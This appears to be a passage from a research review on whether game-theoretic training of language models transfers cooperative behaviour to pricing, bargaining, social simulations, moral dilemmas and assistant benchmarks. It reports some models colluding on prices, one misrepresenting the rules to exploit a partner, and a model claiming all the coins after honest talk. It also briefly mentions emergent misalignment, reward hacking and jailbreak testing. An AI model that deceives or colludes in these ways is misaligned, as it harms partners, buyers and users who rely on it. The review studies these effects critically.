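Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. This result is more damaging because familiar words cannot explain it. If the labels kept their meanings in the reversed table, neither of the simplest shortcuts can explain both results. A model that had learned only to pick a certain label would have kept picking it when the table was reversed, and a model that had learned only to pick a certain row would have ignored the label swap. More likely, the models learned the training prompt as a whole, with a certain label in a certain place, and changing either part disrupted the behavior.

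The held-out games changed neither part much, since "action3" and "action4" kept the numerical order of the old pair. The results of the four transfer tests and the two tests with the original labels therefore contradict each other less than they seem to. The behavior persisted when the researchers changed the payoffs but kept the form of the prompt, and it broke down when they changed the form but kept the payoffs. The opposite pattern would be better evidence of a cooperative disposition.

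### The request for the highest score

Every test prompt in the training format included the request for the highest possible score, not just the prompts for defective coordination. So the selfish reward trained the model to follow an instruction already in the prompt, while the moral rewards trained it to do something else.

The selfish model's defections in new games may be a learned tendency or plain obedience, and the prompts make it impossible to tell which. The moral models cooperated despite the request, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the same sentence was present throughout training. Under the moral rewards, a model that acted on the sentence lost points, so training taught the model to disregard it or to treat it as a cue to print the usual answer. The sentence was already familiar when it appeared again in the stag hunt.

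Testing the models with a neutral request, or a request to do well by both players, would have helped explain their behavior. If the selfish model had kept defecting, it would have been acting on more than the instruction. If the joint-payoff model had chosen the better action in defective coordination when asked for a good result for both players, that would have shown that it could read the payoff table but had never needed to.

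### Prompts without a payoff table

The tests described so far all show the model a table of points. Tennant and colleagues also tried prompts without a table, including one that named the iterated prisoner's dilemma and one that told the story of the two flatmates. With these prompts, the models' choices became more random.

The flatmate story is the more natural test of whether training made the model kinder, since a considerate person doesn't need a payoff table to know that leaving the cleaning to someone else is selfish. The shift toward random choice suggests that whatever the model learned depended on the table, or at least on something that looked like one. The prompt that names the game tests whether fine-tuning tied the behavior to the concept of the prisoner's dilemma. A model's original training contains a great deal of text about that game, most of it about cooperating and defecting.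 If the behavior had been tied to the concept, the name should have been enough to bring it back, provided the model could tell which label stood for cooperating.

Neither result proves that the model learned only to respond to the table. Even if it acquired some preference for helping, a model this small may fail to connect a story about housework with a choice between "action3" and "action4", and would then answer at random.

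Three further prompts involved no dilemma, and neither answer to them helped or harmed anyone. If a trained model leans toward "action3" on these prompts, the training may have changed how it acts whenever someone asks it for a move, even without a payoff table. Or the model may have matched the new labels to the old ones by number, as Tennant and colleagues suggest. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, because a cooperative disposition gives no reason to choose either answer when neither has consequences, while a preference for the lower number still does. Only a prompt with consequences and no familiar labels could favor the first explanation. The flatmate story comes closest to such a prompt, and the behavior faded there.

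### What a small model and one-word answers can show

Gemma2-2b-it is small, which made it practical to repeat the experiment with many rewards and seeds but also limits the conclusions. To act on joint payoff in a new game, a model has to find four cells in a table, add the numbers in each, predict its partner's move and compare two averages. A small model may be unable to do this in a single step, in which case it couldn't show a concern for joint payoff in the matrix games even if it had one. Its failure in defective coordination may come from weak arithmetic, a learned habit, or both, if weak arithmetic made a habit the only policy it could learn.

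The model answered with a single label, which makes this worse because it could not work through the table in writing and the researchers had no written reasoning to inspect.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) argue that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to prove that the model generalized. They add that rewarding only the output does not show how the model reaches its decisions. They instead trained Qwen-3-4B, a model about twice the size of Gemma2-2b-it, with a reward that combined the right choice and the right kind of reasoning. The training examples came from 680 moral scenarios in an existing collection, MoralChoice, each offering two actions on which human annotators disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist and picked the action that fit each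 view.

On scenarios that were not in the training set, the model's score for alignment with utilitarian reasoning rose by 0.757 and its score for deontological reasoning by 0.450. To compute these scores, An and Du took the share of answers that fit each of three schools of ethics and passed the shares through a formula that makes them add up to 1. A setting in the formula, called the temperature, can stretch the differences between them. At a temperature of 1, the utilitarian score could rise by at most about 0.42, even if the model went from never choosing the utilitarian action to always choosing it and did the reverse for the other two schools. The gain of 0.757 therefore means that An and Du used a lower temperature, not that three quarters of the model's choices changed.

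The new scenarios also came from the same collection as the training scenarios and kept the same two-option form. They test more than a change of labels would, since each scenario tells a different story and a model cannot succeed by always choosing option A. But the test stays within one format, much as the stag hunt did for Tennant and colleagues, and it involves no game or partner.

### Larger models and a different game

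Arth Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, a preprint under review, applied this training to larger models, Gemma-2 with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat for up to 200 episodes. One version of each model was rewarded with its own points plus a moral judgment of its move, following Tennant and colleagues. A second was rewarded with its own points plus a score from 0 to 4 for its written moral reasoning, given by a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A third was rewarded with its own points alone.

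The largest model cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before any training, which made the experiment difficult. In one set of runs, the reward for moral moves applied to only 10 of 3,040 answers. Cooperation this close to the ceiling also makes transfer hard to detect, and this becomes a practical problem as models grow. Repeating the original study on a strong model would require a game in which that model still defects.

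Singh's evaluation used 200 items from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions about whether an action is wrong or an excuse is reasonable, scored against human judgments. Singh did not test other matrix games. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Untrained | Own points only | Moral reward for moves | Moral reward for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 27 billion | 78.0 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
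| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 81.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 62.5 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

After moral training, the largest model's accuracy at matching human moral judgments fell from 78.0% to 66.5% on 200 questions, while the two smaller models barely changed. Singh checked that the model still answered in a readable form, so the drop reflects different judgments and not garbled output. The margins of error for the two figures just overlap, but a second set of runs with five seeds, which mixed role-play instructions into a quarter of the training episodes, gave nearly the same gap. Those runs also included the kind of control that the study of the four games lacked, a model that received random rewards for equally free-form answers. Its accuracy stayed at 78% with or without the role-play instructions, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

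It is odd that the reward for moves changed so many answers when it almost never applied. Singh proposes that rare but consistent signals can still steer the training, and admits that the random reward is a poor match for a reward that seldom applies. Some other property of a sparse reward could be responsible. The training did affect this model's answers outside the game, but it did not improve its moral judgment. On 30 short stories with four possible actions, the results were small and mixed. After training with the reward for moves, the average harmfulness of the model's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 27-billion model and rose from 0.050 to 0.072 for the 9-billion Gemma.

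Changing the game may matter more than changing the model. *Pedagogical Games*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, tests whether explicit moral rewards in purely numerical games can produce cooperative dispositions that transfer. It varies the complexity of the games, the capability of the model and the realism of the tests. It reports that a model trained only on such games, with no moral language in the prompts, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to the games. This is much broader transfer than from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt. But the effect appeared only after training on iterated public goods games, and 35% is the largest reduction, not the typical one.

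Players of the public goods game choose an amount instead of a label, which leaves a model fewer shortcuts and could explain the difference in transfer. If the result holds up, the narrow transfer from the prisoner's dilemma may be due more to how little that game requires a model to learn than to a limit on whether games can teach cooperation.

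## Transfer to negotiation, markets and open-ended social simulations

Most of the tests so far gave the model a short list of moves and scored one answer at a time. Sellers and negotiators act over many steps, often by talking, without a list of permitted moves. A change in behavior in these settings would have to come from something broader than a preference for a label or a table row.

### Two sellers in a prisoner's dilemma

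Wei Lu and colleagues ran a pricing test in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. It used three versions of GPT-4o: the base model, and the selfish and moral versions that they had fine-tuned on written solutions to a prisoner's dilemma. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 a unit to make, and both set a price in every round. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller's sales are

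100 × e^(8 − 4p) / (e^(8 − 4p) + e^(8 − 4r) + 1)

A lower price takes buyers from the rival and also attracts people who would otherwise buy nothing, whom the 1 in the denominator represents.

If the sellers meet only once and each cares only about its own profit, both charge about $1.47. This is the Nash price, at which neither can earn more by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.93 for each. The sales formula gives the following profits per round, with the row seller's profit first.

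| | Rival charges $1.93 | Rival charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges $1.93 | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| Seller charges $1.47 | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

The sellers' payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, and charging $1.93 is the cooperative move. But at that price buyers buy 73 units a round instead of 94 and pay about 45 cents more for each. By the standard measure of consumer surplus for this kind of demand, buyers lose about $39 a round, while the two sellers together gain $23.

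A model that had learned to cooperate with the other player in any setting should therefore raise prices toward $1.93, while one that cared about everyone its actions affect should keep prices low if it considered the buyers. The prompt mentions buyers only to state that none would pay more than $4.51.

The moral version's training objective also favors high prices. It gave half its weight to the model's own payoff and half to the payoff the model would get if the other player followed the same strategy, an idea from Kant's ethics. The second half favors the monopoly price, because two sellers charging the same price earn the most there. Two sellers who followed the full objective exactly would settle at about $1.71, slightly more than halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

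### What the three versions charged

Each pair of sellers played three runs of 300 rounds and could not send each other messages. In every round, each seller saw its recent prices and profits, its rival's prices, and its own earlier notes on plans and insights, then replied with updated notes and a new price.

Lu and colleagues adapted two prompts from earlier work on collusion between language models. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned an agreement with the rival. The prompt they call collusive warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The competitive one encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that undercutting a rival usually leads to more sales. The average prices over the last 20 rounds were as follows.

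| Pair of sellers | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two base models | $1.84 | $1.53 | $0.31 |
| Two selfish versions | $1.73 | $1.48 | $0.25 |
| Two moral versions | $1.64 | $1.44 | $0.20 |

The moral versions set the lowest prices under both prompts, whereas a habit of cooperating with the other player would have raised prices. Under the collusive prompt, the base models' prices were 81% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and the moral versions' prices were 37% of the way. Under the competitive prompt, the moral versions set prices below the Nash price.

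Lu and colleagues interpret the low prices as consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. That interpretation holds only if "everyone" includes the buyers, but the training objective covered only the two players. At $1.44, a higher price would have improved both halves of the objective, because the seller would have earned more by raising its price alone, and still more if its rival had done the same. So the moral version either learned a concern for outsiders that its training examples did not contain, or was not applying its trained objective.

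The moral sellers may have charged low prices for reasons other than concern for buyers. Lu and colleagues observed that these sellers responded quickly to the competitive prompt, took more risks, and barely changed their prices after settling on them. A seller that cuts its price early and keeps it there will end up with a low price whether or not it cares about buyers.

Fine-tuning itself may also have contributed. The selfish version also charged less than the base model, and its drop was more than half the moral version's under both prompts. Lu and colleagues had no version fine-tuned on neutral data, so moral training could account for as little as the gap between the selfish and moral versions, which was 9 cents under one prompt and 4 under the other. Gaps of this size are weak evidence because there were three runs per condition and each price depended on earlier rounds.

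When a moral seller faced a selfish one, both charged about $1.49 under the competitive prompt. Under the collusive prompt, the moral seller charged $1.68 and the selfish one $1.66. The moral seller's prices were higher than when it faced a copy of itself. A seller protecting buyers would have no reason to charge them more because its rival was selfish.

The pricing test shows that training on a prisoner's dilemma can change behavior in a task with no payoff table, no labeled moves and hundreds of rounds, but it is much less clear that cooperation carried over. Low prices are not clearly the right answer either, because an assistant that sets prices for a user has a duty to that user, who asked for profit.

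### Dividing goods, with and without messages

Bargaining is a cleaner test than pricing because everyone affected takes part in the negotiation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models in three two-player environments of ten rounds each.

The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed "A" and "B" and the game's name left out. In the second, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind, and both players can see all the values. Each player says how many of each kind it wants, and if the claims exceed the supply, the players split the items in proportion to their claims.

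The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds a message. Ten coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the better rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player knows only its own hand, sends one free-text message and then claims a number of coins. Both see the hands and claims before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If the player who values the coins more gets all ten, the average is 50.

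Piche and colleagues first used ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which both players learn at once and each learns only from its own points. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all learned to play greedily in all three environments. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started out partly cooperative but lost that cooperation during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins, so they would have looked cooperative to someone who read only their conversation.

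They then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes the credit that a model gets for each move. Simplified, the credit is

A + k × B × S

A measures how much better the model did from that move onward than in comparable games, and B is the same quantity for the other player. S is a running total of the model's own earlier results in the game, weighted toward recent rounds, and k sets the strength of the extra term. That term rewards moves that help the other player when the model has been doing well (S is positive) and penalizes them when it has been doing badly (S is negative). This encourages reciprocity without a rule to copy the other player.

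Piche and colleagues compared the resulting models with one trained on its own points and one trained on the sum of both players' points. The summed reward is much like the joint-payoff reward in the four-game study by Tennant and colleagues. The table gives each model's own average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Training | Against its own copy | Against a greedy model | Against a model trained on joint points |
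|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| Joint points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 44.9 |

The joint-points model cooperates almost perfectly with itself but loses badly to a greedy partner. The Advantage Alignment model scores somewhat lower in self-play but protects itself far better against such a partner. Two of its eight runs ended in greedy play, which isn't visible in its average.

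However, it earned 44.9 against the joint-points model's 37.1, and in Split No-Comm it earned 134 against an unconditional cooperator's 102.7. A model that cared about its partner's result would have had no reason to take extra from a partner that was already generous. "Cooperates when it has to" describes these results better than "has a cooperative disposition".

The Advantage Alignment model held up against opponents it had not trained with. Piche and colleagues froze one player and trained a new model to earn as much as possible against it. When the frozen player was GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, a much larger open model from OpenAI, the new model learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. The new model learned to cooperate with the frozen Advantage Alignment model because nothing else earned more.

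Piche and colleagues tested their models against new opponents, but they trained a separate model for each of the three environments and did not test any model from one environment in another. Their only other transfer test was whether the training method worked on a different model family. They repeated the Trust-and-Split training on Olmo 3, and all three runs broke down into malformed output.

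The missing test would need little new training. Each trained model is a LoRA adapter on the same Qwen model, so researchers could load the prisoner's dilemma adapter and run it in Trust-and-Split. It seems likely to do poorly, since Piche and colleagues found that behavior was sensitive to the requested answer format, and a policy over "A" and "B" doesn't obviously translate into a number of coins. If it did well, that would be better evidence of a general tendency to reciprocate than any of the three separate results.

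### From matrix games to simulated social life

Several simulators are even less like payoff-table games. In SOTOPIA, two characters with private goals talk within a given scenario. A judge model then scores each character on several dimensions, including progress toward its goal (0 to 10) and the effect on the relationship (−5 to 5) (*SDPO*, 2025). Concordia is a library for open-ended role play in which another language model acts as game master (*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, 2026). In GovSim, a group of models shares a resource that regrows, such as fish in a lake.

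No known study has trained a model on matrix games and then tested it in SOTOPIA, Concordia or GovSim. *Pedagogical Games* tested its models in interactive environments that measured harmful actions, not bargaining or sharing.

The closest study is probably *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on matrix games, tic-tac-toe, mathematics or the party game Who's the Spy, in which players describe a secret word and vote on whose word is different. The matrix-game training pushed the model toward equilibrium play, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma means defecting. It therefore tested whether strategic reasoning carries over, and if anything it trained against cooperation.

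Lyu and colleagues tested the models on every game and on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The figures are percentages. Those for Who's the Spy come from 100 rounds against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model and training | Matrix games | Who's the Spy | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, untrained | 40 | 25 | 75.4 |
| 7 billion, matrix games | 64 | 27 | 76.2 |
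| 7 billion, mathematics | 39 | 18 | 75.9 |
| 1.5 billion, untrained | 7 | 2 | 27.6 |
| 1.5 billion, matrix games | 44 | 14 | 64.1 |
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 21 | 9 | 65.9 |

The larger model improved a lot at matrix games and hardly at all at the two social tasks. The smaller one improved at everything, but mathematics training raised its SocialIQA score slightly more than the games did. Its SocialIQA score before training was below the one-third expected from guessing on three-option questions, so it had probably been failing to answer in the required form. Any training that fixed this would have looked like a gain in social understanding. Its increase from 2 to 14 wins in Who's the Spy is better evidence of a real gain, though tic-tac-toe training raised its wins to 21.

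Transfer is clearer in studies that train models on conversation from the start. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained four small models on simulated dialogues from SOTOPIA-π, a collection of 1,773 synthetic scenarios. A separate model scored every utterance on six dimensions, such as progress toward the goal, rapport and staying in character. The study then tested the trained models on 259 held-out scenarios and on AgentSense, a benchmark built from film and television scripts that also includes conversations among several people.

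The trained models reached their goals more often, by an average of 10.7 percentage points on the held-out scenarios and 9.6 on AgentSense. The gains on AgentSense ranged from 1.2 points for a Llama model that already succeeded 86% of the time to 21.8 for the small Gemma model, which started at 46%. The Llama model's high starting rate again left little room to measure improvement. Relationship scores also rose on average for every model. These results show that the training transferred to new stories and new partners.

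But the goal being scored is the model's own. In one example, a character named Ethan must get a friend to play a board game faster without offending him. The base model was polite and waited for the friend to suggest a time limit, which earned it no credit. The trained model proposed a timer, got a firm agreement on ninety seconds, and left the relationship just as good. It showed tact, which a considerate person needs, but which also helps a salesman pursue his own goals.

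In the same comparison, a Qwen model trained with an earlier method, *Sotopia-RL* (2025), reached its goal in 48.6% of held-out conversations, up from 42.3% for the base model, but its relationship score fell from 0.31 to 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither score measures what the other character gained or gave up, so training in SOTOPIA could make a model more persuasive without making it more cooperative. A transfer study that used SOTOPIA would need to score both characters' goals.

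Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, also found that skills can transfer between conversational tasks. They fine-tuned models on one dialogue game at a time and tested them on others. Some games gained more from training on another game than from training on the game itself, and games about space and exploration transferred best. Those games mostly rely on shared abilities such as tracking a map, so a similar pattern for cooperation games might reflect better tracking of the game state.

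GovSim has the same problem. If cooperation training made its shared pool last longer, researchers would still have to find out whether the model had become less greedy or better at predicting the next round. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses, the pool holds up to 100 units, and whatever remains after each harvest doubles, up to that limit. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes that the usual group has five members. If each takes 10 units a round, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the group can harvest 600 units over twelve rounds. If each takes 20 in the first round, the pool is empty and the total is 100. Restraint thus benefits a selfish member who can plan ahead, provided that the others also hold back. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in the original GovSim experiments to poor reasoning about the long-term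 effects of harvesting.

The moral version of GPT-4o would be worth testing in GovSim. The simulator can give each player a hint about what would happen to the resource if everyone took as much as that player plans to take, which is close to the reasoning in that version's training examples. Researchers would have to leave out the hint, as *Theory of Scene* does, to see whether the model reasons this way without it. Unlike in the pricing game, the choice that works if all players adopt it harms no outsider, so the Kantian objective and a concern for others lead to the same harvest.

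*SocialGym* (2026) may offer the most convenient setting for a direct test of transfer. It puts 22 games in one system, including six matrix games, four economic games and a range of games with negotiation, bluffing or hidden roles. A program decides every outcome, so no judge model is needed. A researcher could train a model on the matrix games and measure the change in all the others. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) provides a suitable design for 15 matrix games. Each model trains on one game and plays all 15 with randomized labels, and its scores are compared with those from before training. Extending that design to games with conversation would show where the effect of the training fades.

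## Transfer to questionnaires, moral dilemmas and assistant tasks

Sellers and negotiators face another party who responds to what they do. A model that fills in a questionnaire, judges a car crash or answers a request for help usually doesn't, so it has no partner to reciprocate with and no joint payoff to raise. If game training changes these answers, it has affected how the model answers in general, though not necessarily its concern for others. In Singh's largest model, for example, moral rewards in a game moved its moral judgments further from human ones.

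### Selfish training and three measures of selfishness

Most of the studies so far trained models to cooperate, but Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained one that learned to defect (*Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, NeurIPS 2025 workshop). They used reinforcement learning to maximize the model's own payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who kept cooperating, so defecting always earned more. They then gave the model three tests that contain no prisoner's dilemma.

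The first was the dictator game. The second was social value orientation, a measure of how much weight someone puts on another person's payoff. In the form that *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses, six questions each ask for a choice among ways to split points between "You" and "Other", and the answers produce an index and a label. The standard index is an angle:

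angle = arctan((O − 50) / (Y − 50))

Y is the average number of points the person keeps, and O is the average number the other person gets. Someone who always takes the most points available averages 92.5 and leaves the other person about 50, which gives an angle close to 0° and the label "individualistic". Someone who always picks the largest total can average 80 points for each side, which gives 45° and the label "prosocial". Angles above about 57° count as altruistic, and those below about −12° count as competitive.

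The third was the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, in which people rate their agreement with 18 statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Half the statements concern admiration, such as believing oneself to be special, and half concern rivalry, such as wanting competitors to fail.

Jiao and colleagues found that the model consistently behaved more selfishly and individualistically after training than before. Their abstract does not include the size of the change or the model's name.

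The three tests differ in how closely they resemble the training game. The dictator game and the social value orientation questions both offer amounts for the model and for someone else. A model that had learned to pick whatever gives it the most points would look selfish on both, even if it treated people no differently elsewhere. That habit would still be broader than a preference for a label. The questionnaire offers no points, so a higher score there is harder to explain as point-seeking. But every statement is scored in the same direction, so a model that had merely drifted toward high numbers would look more narcissistic. A second model, trained for equally long on random rewards, would help rule out such drift.

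### What selfish training implies for prosocial training

Rewarding cooperation may not make a model more generous on the same three tests, because chat models tend to start out generous. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, cites a dictator game experiment by Brookins and colleagues in which a language model gave recipients a fairer share on average than people do. Selfish training has a lot of room to change such a model, but cooperative training may have little.

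The two kinds of training may also teach different things. Exploiting a partner who keeps cooperating conflicts with the helpful character that developers give their assistants, and a model could adjust by becoming more selfish in general. Cooperating already fits that character, so the same number of training steps might teach only the format of the game. Peysakhovich and Rand suspected a similar asymmetry in their human players.

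The effects of selfish or flawed training do not always spread. Betley, Warncke and colleagues report in *Nature* that training a model on one flawed task can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. But *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on its tasks and did not become broadly misaligned. Evidence that good behavior spreads comes mainly from training outside games, such as OpenAI's work on beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Jiao and colleagues' result makes broad transfer from a matrix game more plausible, but it does not show that cooperation transfers as easily as defection.

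### What the moral version of GPT-4o had learned

Lu and colleagues, who ran the pricing test in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained models in both directions. Each version learned from 400 worked solutions to a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, with different payoffs in every example. The solutions assumed that 33% of other players cooperate when moving first, calculated the expected payoffs in writing, and gave an answer such as "1|0|0", with one digit per decision.

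Lu and colleagues ran 50 sessions per model to test how moral training changed play in the training game. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

| Cooperates when | Base GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% | 30% |
| The first player cooperated | 98% | 0% | 89% | 31% |
| The first player defected | 2% | 0% | 6% | 6% |

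The moral version cooperated no more than the base model. It was less likely to reciprocate a partner's cooperation, but only under one of the six sets of payoffs, where it reciprocated 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the base model. The payoffs in that set were 90 for defecting against a cooperator, 45 each for mutual cooperation, 15 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. Under the other five sets, it always reciprocated.

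Those payoffs are unusual because exploitation produces a larger total than mutual cooperation, 100 points against 90. If both players cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second, and are equally likely to have either role, each averages 50 points, compared with 45 if they always cooperate. The moral version's training objective favors that arrangement. So the training seems to have taught GPT-4o to respond to payoffs, which the base model hardly did, rather than to cooperate more. Since its cooperation did not increase in this game, a change in its answers to other tasks is unlikely to come from a greater willingness to cooperate.

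### Self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues call their moral test the Moral Machine, but they took the questions from a 2016 survey study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. In these questions, a self-driving car must either stay on course and kill pedestrians or swerve and kill whoever is inside. GPT-4o often refused to answer, so the researchers added an instruction explaining that the scenarios were hypothetical research. They then ran 200 sessions with each of the three models for each of two studies.

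In the first study, the car holds one passenger, either the respondent or someone else, and there are ten pedestrians. All three models chose swerving as the moral option every time, compared with 74% to 79% of people. The base model was already at 100%, so this question could not have shown an improvement.

The base model's answers to two further questions left some room for change. When asked how manufacturers would program such cars, it predicted 49% of the time that a car with someone else inside would protect its passenger. The selfish version predicted this 0% of the time and the moral version 4%. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger) to 100 (save the most lives), the base model averaged 88 when someone else was the passenger. Both fine-tuned versions averaged almost exactly 100, so the selfish version moved as far as the moral one. Both had practiced comparing numbers and choosing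 the larger, which would explain why both favored ten lives over one.

The second study measures respondents' willingness to buy each type of car. Respondents now imagine being in the car with a coworker or a family member, and there are 20 pedestrians. The figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Type of car and fellow passenger | Base GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version | People |
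|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives, family member | 65.8 | 20.0 | 65.9 | 27 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 71.4 | 87.5 | 67.0 | 36.5 |
| Protects its passengers, family member | 13.8 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 46.4 |
| Protects its passengers, coworker | 21.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 41.3 |

People approve of cars that save the most lives but would rather buy one that protects them as passengers. None of the models reversed its preference in this way. Lu and colleagues emphasize that the moral version gave nearly the same answer for family members and coworkers. They attribute this to a Kantian rule that treats everyone alike.

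The evidence for that interpretation is thin. A buyer who asked what would happen if everyone bought the same car should prefer the life-saving one more strongly than before, but the moral version was almost exactly as willing to buy it as the base model. The gap between family and coworker did shrink by 4.4 points, from 5.6 to 1.2, but the margin of error on that reduction is about 4.6 points if the sessions are independent. The moral version's interest in the protective car also fell, but the selfish version's fell further.

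The selfish version changed much more, but the change doesn't look selfish. The respondent sits in the car in both scenarios, so a buyer who cared only about its own survival would want the protective car in both. The selfish version had almost no interest in that car and was very willing to buy one that would sacrifice both it and a coworker. Its answer changed when the coworker was replaced by a family member, which Lu and colleagues read as self-interest responding to higher stakes. That reading requires counting the family member's life as part of the buyer's own interest while leaving out the buyer's own life.

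Its answers were also oddly extreme. For the family scenario, Lu and colleagues report an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 40.1, which is what 200 sessions would produce if the answer was 100 in 40 of them and 0 in the rest. This could be an effect of the training format, in which every answer was a one or a zero. But the moral version was trained on the same format and did use the middle of the scale, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

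The dilemma results show that a small amount of game training can change answers about cars and families. They are much weaker evidence that the moral objective transferred.

### Four assistant benchmarks

Lu and colleagues also ran four standard tests of assistant behavior. They report results for "the fine-tuned model" without saying whether it was the selfish or the moral version, so the results can't be credited to moral training in particular.

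StrongREJECT tests resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Lu and colleagues sampled 100 harmful requests, combined each with several disguises, and had a program grade how harmful the answers were. The score measures safety against the most effective 10% of disguises for each request. XSTest tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Its score is the share of 500 requests that the model answered fully. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. Higher scores are better in every row.

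| Benchmark | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Base GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| XSTest | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The jailbreak result is by far the largest, and with 100 requests it is much too large to be sampling noise. The gain on XSTest is small. Lu and colleagues report it as 0.08, but that would put the base model at 0.88, and they give 0.92 in the same sentence. The SimpleQA score barely changed, which suggests that the training did not damage the model's factual knowledge.

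The fourth test, BBQ, measures reliance on social stereotypes. A typical question describes two people, for example an older and a younger man, and asks which of them struggles with technology. Some questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't contain the answer, and for these the correct choice is "unknown". The fine-tuned model got 97% right on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the best result among the models compared. When it did choose a person in an ambiguous question, it picked the one who goes against the stereotype 57% of the time, compared with 18% for o1. The 57% is based on few answers. In 1,000 ambiguous questions, a model with 97% accuracy would name a person only 30 times, about 17 against the stereotype and 13 in line with it.

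### What else could have raised the scores

Like the pricing test, the benchmark tests had no neutrally fine-tuned control model, and several features of the training could have raised the benchmark scores without making the model more moral.

Every training example included a step-by-step calculation. A model that reasons before answering may be more likely to notice a disguised request for something harmful. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length, and it also did well on StrongREJECT. If this explains the result, training on 400 worked solutions to geometry problems might have had a similar effect.

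The system prompts in the training data for both versions also told the model to state its assumptions whenever the data were "incomplete or ambiguous". That is good preparation for BBQ, where the correct answer to an ambiguous question is that the text doesn't settle it.

Fine-tuning may instead have damaged some of the abilities that jailbreaks rely on. Some jailbreaks require the model to play an elaborate role or decode a scrambled request, and a model that fails to do so may give a confused but harmless answer. The XSTest and SimpleQA scores are evidence against a general decline, but neither test uses disguised requests. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that supervised training on mathematics alone often made Qwen3-14B forget general skills, while reinforcement learning on the same subject did not. That experiment used a different model and different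 data, so it shows only that supervised training on a narrow subject can weaken skills outside that subject.

The comparison figures may also not all be measured the same way. Lu and colleagues define SimpleQA accuracy and hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers) over attempted answers only, so the two should add up to 1. For o1 they add up to 0.87 (0.46 and 0.41), which suggests that o1's figures are calculated over all questions, including unanswered ones. If Lu and colleagues took some comparison scores from published reports, those models may have faced different questions or a different grader. The same doubt would apply to the base model's 0.22 on StrongREJECT, which makes the gain look so large.

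The study already has a partial control, since it trained two versions of the same model, one with a moral objective and one with a selfish objective, for the same length of time and in the same format. Running all four benchmarks on both would show whether the moral content mattered. If the selfish version also resisted 84% of jailbreaks, the moral objective could not be the reason.

### Scores and ordinary conversation

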